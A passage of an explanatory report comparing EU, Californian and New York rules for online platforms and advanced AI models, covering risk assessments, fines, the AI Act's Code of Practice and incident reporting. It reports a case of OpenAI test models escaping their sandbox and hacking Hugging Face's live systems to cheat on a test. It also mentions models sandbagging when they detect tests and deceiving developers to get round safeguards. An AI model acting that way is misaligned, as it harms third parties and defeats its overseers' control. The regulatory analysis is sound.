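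TikTok may have had better evidence than the Commission. Martin recounts an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that TikTok had used about 10 percent of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing this group with other users could show how well the changes worked, and only the company can run such an experiment. A risk assessment would be far more useful if it had to include the results of such experiments.

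In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on signals such as viewing time when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The legislature would itself set a limit for this one danger instead of waiting for each company to find a suitable safeguard.

### What companies measured and left out

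Companies published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups reported that the assessments paid too little attention to how the design of the companies' platforms contributes to harm, and gave little data to show that safeguards worked. The coalition is not neutral, because it wants strict enforcement, but the Commission, which had access to internal documents, has since found similar gaps.

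Ernicke reports in *Digital Services Act* that the online marketplace AliExpress underestimated how many illegal products it offered because it relied on a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. A partial metric can make a marketplace look safer when its moderation software gets worse, if the metric counts only the illegal listings that the software catches.

Temu, another marketplace, based its assessment on general information about online shopping rather than on information about its own service. Test purchases for the Commission had shown that Temu shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe products, including baby toys and small electronics. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a similar problem at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Commission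 called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence of how many of these children use its services.

The audits should catch such gaps, but their overall verdicts are hard to interpret. An auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. A company with an incomplete advertising archive can therefore get the same verdict as one that has ignored a danger to children. The number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how dangerous the services are, so readers need the ratings for individual duties.

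The auditor also depends on the company for its fee, much as the FAA's representatives at Boeing depended on Boeing for their salaries. The Act limits this conflict of interest by barring auditors from selling the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. An auditor also may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years.

### The first three fines

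By early December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the Act.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 5, 2025 | €120 million | A misleading paid "verified" badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers |
| Temu | May 28, 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 20, 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the same risk |

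The first fine under the Act, against X (formerly Twitter), concerned transparency, and Temu's was the first for a poor risk assessment. RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026) reports that the Commission found Temu had not diligently identified, analysed or assessed the risks. The fine was roughly 0.4 percent of the parent company's 2024 sales of about $54 billion, far below the 6 percent maximum.

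AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said it had made significant improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The fine covered its conduct until at least June 2025, when the Commission accepted its commitments to improve. A penalty for the earlier period seems fair, because otherwise a company could ignore the Act until it was investigated and then avoid a fine by promising to improve.

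A fined company must also fix the problem. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to analyse its own service, use "reliable metrics" and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. Three weeks later the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's safeguards were inadequate too. Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not act on that assessment by prioritising them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026).

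Some cases end without a fine. In November the European Commission accepted Meta's promises to make it easier to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). But on December 3 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to deal with fraudulent advertisements, which had appeared on users' screens in the EU billions of times.

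### Companies that define the risk they are judged on

Critics object that a company under the Act chooses how to measure a risk, what to compare it with and how much of it to tolerate. It also has a reason to avoid a thorough assessment, which would give the Commission evidence against it. Meta earns money from advertisements, including fraudulent ones, as opioid wholesalers earned money from the suspicious orders they were supposed to report. Critics make a similar objection to the EU's AI Act.

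The best defence of self-assessment is that the company makes only the first assessment, which regulators can reject. The European Commission fined Temu and AliExpress for defining their risks too narrowly. Sarah K concludes that regulators now expect companies to base their assessments on independent research and real-world evidence. The company has to be involved anyway, because it holds the data and can test changes to its own service.

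But the correction can take years. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk of scam advertisements remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly assessments. The Commission opened its case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary finding. Unlike a drug company, which loses sales while the FDA waits for better evidence, a platform keeps its revenue during an investigation, and users bear the harm. The critics are therefore right about the first few years of a new risk, when a quick answer would help most.

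Giving outside researchers access could shorten the delay, because they do not have to wait for the Commission to open a case. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). X's obstruction of researchers is therefore more serious than it might appear.

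### A law that does not define "systemic"

The Act lists systemic risks without saying what makes a risk systemic. Hacker and colleagues summarise several objections to this. One is that an open-ended list invites political pressure and bargaining between platforms and regulators. Another is that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, with no principled basis for choosing between them. A third, constitutional objection concerns how much political discretion the law grants, and to whom.

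Defenders can reply that an open list can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee. The list's vagueness has also mattered little in the cases that ended in fines for poor risk management, because unsafe toys and counterfeit clothes are plainly illegal. It matters much more for TikTok's feed, because officials who ask a company to show fewer lawful videos on some subject need a clear account of the harm. Without one, a later Commission could use the same power against opinions it dislikes. The Commission's focus on repetition instead of individual videos is a sensible safeguard against this.

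The Act also contains little on risks that arise between companies, compared with financial regulation. Each platform assesses its own service, but a fraudster can move from one platform to the next, and a teenager may see similar videos on three apps in one evening. National regulators and the Commission must publish a yearly report on the most common risks, which can reveal shared problems. But the Act does not require a joint exercise like the Bank of England's, in which each firm would have to respond to what the others do.

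### Why this Act may be better than the AI Act

Hacker and colleagues nevertheless argue that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They derive four criteria from older definitions: the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether complex connections make it spread unpredictably. They consider failures of one widely used model, failures of several similar models, and AI built into platforms and into institutions such as the police. Their clearest platform example is the AI model Grok, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people on X without their consent.

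They mainly object that the AI Act covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. An older model can drop out of that group when a better one appears, even though it is just as dangerous, whereas the Digital Services Act covers a platform as long as it has enough users. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act also requires a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, which fits poorly with harms such as the loss of dignity or trust.

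Hacker and colleagues test the Digital Services Act and the AI Act on hallucinations, false statements that an AI model presents as fact. If a large search engine gives voters false information about an election, the Digital Services Act clearly applies. It is doubtful whether the AI Act does, because better models tend to hallucinate less. One study they cite measured hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, both now long outdated. A better model's errors may still do more harm because they are more convincing, but Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow basis for calling the risk systemic.

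Their criticism of the AI Act's definition is convincing, but their comparison favours harms that depend on reaching many people. A model with few users could still be catastrophic if it helped one small group make a biological weapon, and a law based on monthly user numbers would not cover it. Their criteria are also very broad, since all three harms they test (discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage) qualify as systemic. They partly answer this by proposing that the AI Act define systemic risk broadly and set separate thresholds to determine which companies have extra duties. Legislators could then limit the burden on small companies without treating their models as harmless.

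### ChatGPT as a search engine

The two laws now overlap in practice. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under these duties, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, its developer, has until January 2027 to comply. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation.

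Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and it is unclear whether OpenAI must assess the risks from those too. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it may have to, because the Act covers a service's "related systems" as well as the service itself. The broad reading makes more sense, because a teenager who asks ChatGPT about dieting faces much the same danger whether or not it searches the web.

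The answer also affects OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. A recital, which guides how the Act is interpreted, presumes that a model built into a designated platform or search engine meets the corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this presumption can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. An assessment limited to ChatGPT's search results would not meet that condition.

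## Model providers' duties under the EU AI Act

OpenAI must soon assess the risks of ChatGPT as a search engine. Many other products run on the same models, so the EU's AI Act (2024) regulates the models themselves. It puts duties on the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market, and adds stricter duties if the model has "systemic risk".

### Which models have systemic risk

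The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of part of the Act. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the models.

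High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Officials would find this hard to judge for every new model, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) in total. For a standard language model, a common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission's AI Office considers a model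 general-purpose from 10^23 operations if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should usually hear about a model before it is finished. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the duties apply if the Commission is not convinced. In the MetLife case, by contrast, the American Council had the burden of proof.

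The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users, among other things. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but only if it has new reasons.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal critique of the Act, reports that about 25 models already met the threshold in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the largest training runs would use 64 times as much computing power after three years, and a model at the threshold would be far from the most advanced. The Fed's second score for banks had a similar defect, because inflation alone could raise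 a bank's score. The Commission can and should raise the threshold, because otherwise a law aimed at the most advanced models will burden companies whose models are ordinary.

The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Carey points out that it counts only the computing power used in training, so a developer can stay below it by using less in training and more when the model answers questions. Officials can designate models below the threshold, but they have to notice them first.

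### Four duties and a voluntary code

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

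Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Providers can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is an official European standard. Those that follow neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

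The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

### How a provider decides that a model is safe enough

The safety chapter (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it starts by writing a framework that explains how it will manage the risks. The provider gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

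The provider then identifies the risks. It must always consider four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy, democracy or mental health, but it decides which of these are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

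Next, the provider analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and damages in euros, or a word such as "moderate". Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately performing badly because it has detected the test. They also need enough time, which under the Code means at least 20 business days for most tests.

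The provider then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, using a level it sets itself. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail.

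Suppose two providers test how much their models help untrained people with a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons. Company A considers a gain of 20 percentage points in the success rate unacceptable, and company B sets its limit at 50. Each subtracts a safety margin of 5 points, which lowers the limits to 15 and 45. If both models produce a gain of 30 points, company A must hold its model back or add safeguards, while company B may release its model. Both could be following the Code, provided each has justified its limit. Aircraft makers, by contrast, all have to meet the same one-in-a-billion target.

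A provider may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This rule has some force because the provider must commit to its criteria in writing, and it would breach the Code if it ignored test results showing that a model does not meet them.

### Safeguards, reports and outside testers

Safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, and giving access only to vetted users at first. They must withstand attempts to get around them.

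The provider must also stop others from stealing the model, since a thief could remove its safeguards. At a minimum, its security must aim to stop insiders and a criminal group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Foreign intelligence services have far greater resources, but the Code covers them only through a general reference to "other expected threat actors", so a provider could argue that it need not defend against them. Insiders include AI models themselves, which the provider must keep in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to make escape harder.

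By the time the model goes on the market, the provider must send the AI Office a report with the test results, the safeguards and a detailed justification for accepting the risks. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the provider to show only flattering ones. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the provider generally sends an update every six months.

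But the provider does not need the AI Office to approve the report. It can release a model on the day it submits its justification, whereas a drug company has to wait for the FDA's decision. The AI Office can object later, but by then millions of people may be using the model. If the provider has let anyone download the model's parameters, a recall cannot retrieve every copy.

Both the provider's own staff and outside experts must test the model. The outside experts may not depend financially on the provider, which is a stricter condition than the one for Boeing's employees who represented the FAA. A provider can skip outside testing if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that has gone through the process, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is a weakness, because few people can test the most advanced models, and those with the right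 skills may already work for a provider. A provider that uses this exception must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

After release, the provider must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It generally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This access could be more useful than testing before release, because evaluators can keep looking for problems after the commercial deadline has passed.

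### How quickly a provider must report an incident

The Code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
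| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must report an incident even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model was a cause. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is sensible because people report mistakes more readily if they do not expect punishment, as aviation's confidential reporting system shows.

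### When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test, including its flagship Sol, escaped from their sandbox. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to cheat on the test. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's live systems. OpenAI's later technical report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

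This appears to have been a serious cybersecurity breach. If it was, OpenAI had five days under the Code to report it. The public cannot easily check whether a provider meets such a deadline, because the Code does not require providers to publish incident reports.

A company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report such a break-in. The Act's own definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. It does not mention cyberattacks, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of those harms. This is a bad gap, because officials would want to hear about such an attack within days.

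It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that OpenAI was only testing could fall under this exception. The Act applies to providers, and a company normally becomes one by placing a model on the market.

Other parts of the Act suggest wider coverage. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends. A recital also says that a model counts as on the market if the provider builds it into its own product. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some purely internal uses are exempt, but that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Andrš concludes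 that companies cannot assume models they keep in-house are outside the law.

That advice is sound, particularly for a model that a company uses every day to write its code or do its research, since such a model is hard to call a prototype. The case is weaker for a model that exists only to be tested. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whether or not OpenAI meant to sell the model, which is a good reason to read the exception narrowly, but a court may feel bound by its wording. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, the AI Office could avoid the question by relying on Sol's part in the attack.

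### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models released before the duties began must comply by August 2, 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026), but the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models.

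Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing an information request is itself punishable, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher limit applies, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover.

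The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a provider's methods and asks for improvements. This is reasonable while testing methods are still changing, but the talks are not public, and a provider that doubts it will be fined has less reason to improve.

Formal enforcement began on August 24, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser. It opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended.

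The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, Stan reports. The drafters had called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and warned that the Commission would lose the best candidates to Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays more and hires faster. The FAA had 45 people overseeing Boeing alone, and that was too few. The AI Office has to follow several companies whose models change every few months, so with 36 people it will mostly have to rely on the providers' own tests.

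A change to the law may also have weakened the Commission's position towards companies that refuse to sign the Code. The original Article 56, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reworded the article and appears to have removed this power. *Article 56*, an online guide to the amended text, confirms the rewording. The practical loss is probably small, because it was never clear what general validity would have meant for a company that had not signed, and the Commission can still compare that company's methods with the Code when it judges whether they are adequate.

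### Companies that build on someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI products in Europe did not train the underlying model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into four roles.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A company that trains a large language model | Documents the model and has the four extra duties if it has systemic risk |
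| Fine-tuner | A start-up that trains the model further on court rulings | Usually none of the model provider's duties |
| Integrator | A software firm that builds the model into a recruitment tool | If the tool is "high-risk", manages its risks and makes human oversight possible |
| Deployer | An employer that uses the tool | Follows the instructions, oversees the tool and keeps its logs for at least six months |

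The Omnibus has postponed the rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so for now the model provider carries a larger share of the burden than originally intended.

Teichmann argues that duties should follow control, foresight, benefit and capability. The model provider chooses the training data and built-in safeguards, while an employer using a hiring tool built on the model knows which applicants will be assessed and who checks the tool's recommendations. Under *Article 53* of the AI Act (European Commission), the provider must therefore give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. An integrator that believes the provider has broken the rules can complain through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

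A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission. Its 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25, which few companies could afford. This protects small firms, but fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power than that. The original provider has to anticipate this, because the Code requires its safeguards to be robust enough for the way it releases the model.

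According to Teichmann, open models face lighter rules because developers lose control of a model once anyone can download it. That makes sense for harmless models, but developers choose to give up control, and doing so should not free them from responsibility for a dangerous model. Consistent with this view, the Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk.

Carey sees a gap in the separation of models from products. A product built on a model with systemic risk may count as low-risk, so its maker has few duties even though the harm will happen through that product. Under the Code, model providers are to consider the software into which others may build their models, as far as they can foresee it, which partly addresses the gap. Carey accepts that heavier duties for product makers could overburden small companies. For dangers such as help with weapons,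 the model provider is the right party to regulate, because it can add a safeguard once for thousands of products.

### Industry's objections

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay. The EU did not grant it for the model providers' duties.

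Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. Article 55 does not mention outside testers, and the Code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks that may not be serious incidents under the Act. A company can refuse to sign, but it then has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate, with no text defining what would be enough. The objection about trade secrets is weaker, because the Act requires the authorities to keep the information confidential and the Code lets a provider remove sensitive details from anything it publishes.

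The drafters share one of industry's concerns. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they expect hundreds of models to pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a fast, reliable way to contest it.

### Who defines the risk

Carey's main criticism is that the Act leaves too much of the definition of systemic risk to the companies it regulates. A figure such as 10^25 does not specify which harms the law should prevent, so this has to be settled in the Code and the providers' own assessments. Providers know the most about their models and took part in drafting the Code, and Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure over harder questions about rights and democracy. Carey cites as evidence the third draft of the Code, which moved risks to fundamental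 rights from the compulsory list to a list for possible consideration.

The final Code keeps much of that division, but its four compulsory risks limit providers' freedom, because a company cannot decide that biological weapons or loss of control are irrelevant to its model. Carey's criticism still holds for discrimination or privacy, since the provider decides whether the risk is systemic.

The argument for flexibility is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. If a law named a test that is hard for today's models, that test might be useless a year later. Carey acknowledges this problem and notes that rigid rules prevent regulators from adapting, while vague ones leave companies unsure what to do.

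But this argument supports letting providers choose their tests, not their own level of acceptable risk. An aircraft maker chooses how to show that a design is safe, and a drug company designs its own trials, but neither decides how safe its product must be. Defenders of the Code can reply that regulators had decades of crashes to learn from when they set aviation's target, whereas nobody can calculate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. This is true of probabilities but less convincing for capabilities, because the Code already expects each provider to define measurable capability tiers, and a regulator could compare those tiers across companies.

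Competition could lead providers to loosen their own safety requirements. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but it would make that judgment itself. Under the Code, the AI Office can challenge OpenAI's reasoning, though it has no common risk limit to hold the company to.

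## Other laws that reach AI developers

Several leading model providers, including OpenAI, are based in California, which has its own law for the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of such models.

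### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore build an equally dangerous model but would have to publish little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

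AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives the definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
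- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is much narrower than the EU's. It covers only harm from a single incident, which leaves out damage that builds up one person at a time, as Vioxx's did. It also excludes falls in share prices, so a stock market crash set off by AI trading systems would probably not qualify.

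### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

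SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. The company's framework has to cover them, and the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks these models pose every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

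No deaths or injuries were reported from the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if its models had deceived the company in the way the law describes. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

Employees can fill some of these gaps. Staff who work on critical safety risks may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. At Boeing, several employees knew about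 the alarming simulator test but apparently did not tell the FAA. A similar rule might have made it easier for them to speak up, though it would not have required them to.

### The level of risk is the company's choice

SB 53 does not limit how much risk a developer may accept. The developer defines the capability thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures.

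The two providers discussed earlier, which would tolerate gains of 20 and 50 percentage points in a test related to biological weapons, could both comply with SB 53 by publishing their limits and keeping to them. Both could also comply with the EU's Code, but the AI Office can challenge the higher limit, and no California official has an equivalent power.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the developer's voluntary commitments become legally binding. This also gives developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, which are harder to breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The AI Act would allow a fine of 3 percent of revenue.

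Lawmakers weakened the bill on its way through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also removed protection for contractors who report dangers.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It is useful because researchers and journalists can compare companies' published frameworks, whereas most of what providers send the EU's AI Office is confidential. Large developers also face penalties for materially false statements about their risks. But disclosure improves safety only if somebody can put pressure on a company whose published limits are too loose, and SB 53 gives no official that power.

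### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would therefore have helped decide how much risk was acceptable, much as they decide how careful a driver must be. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed the prohibition.

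The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and requires a published framework, but it is stricter in other ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to oversee developers. The office may matter more than the fines, because a permanent staff can build the expertise to question a company's framework.

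### Attempts to override the states

Developers would rather follow one national law than fifty state laws, and some members of Congress want to stop states from regulating AI at all. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Republicans tried again that November with language that would have blocked states from enforcing such laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

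In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only Congress or a court can override SB 53.

More recent proposals would preempt state laws but impose federal requirements on developers in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within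 hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

A Senate draft goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The Senate was still negotiating the text in September.

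The Senate's trade would be good for dealing with catastrophic risks. A power to block a release would do more than SB 53's disclosure rules, and a federal agency could draw on classified weapons knowledge that a state lacks. The trade would be bad if Congress kept the override but dropped the blocking power during negotiations, as California's lawmakers dropped the audits.

### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

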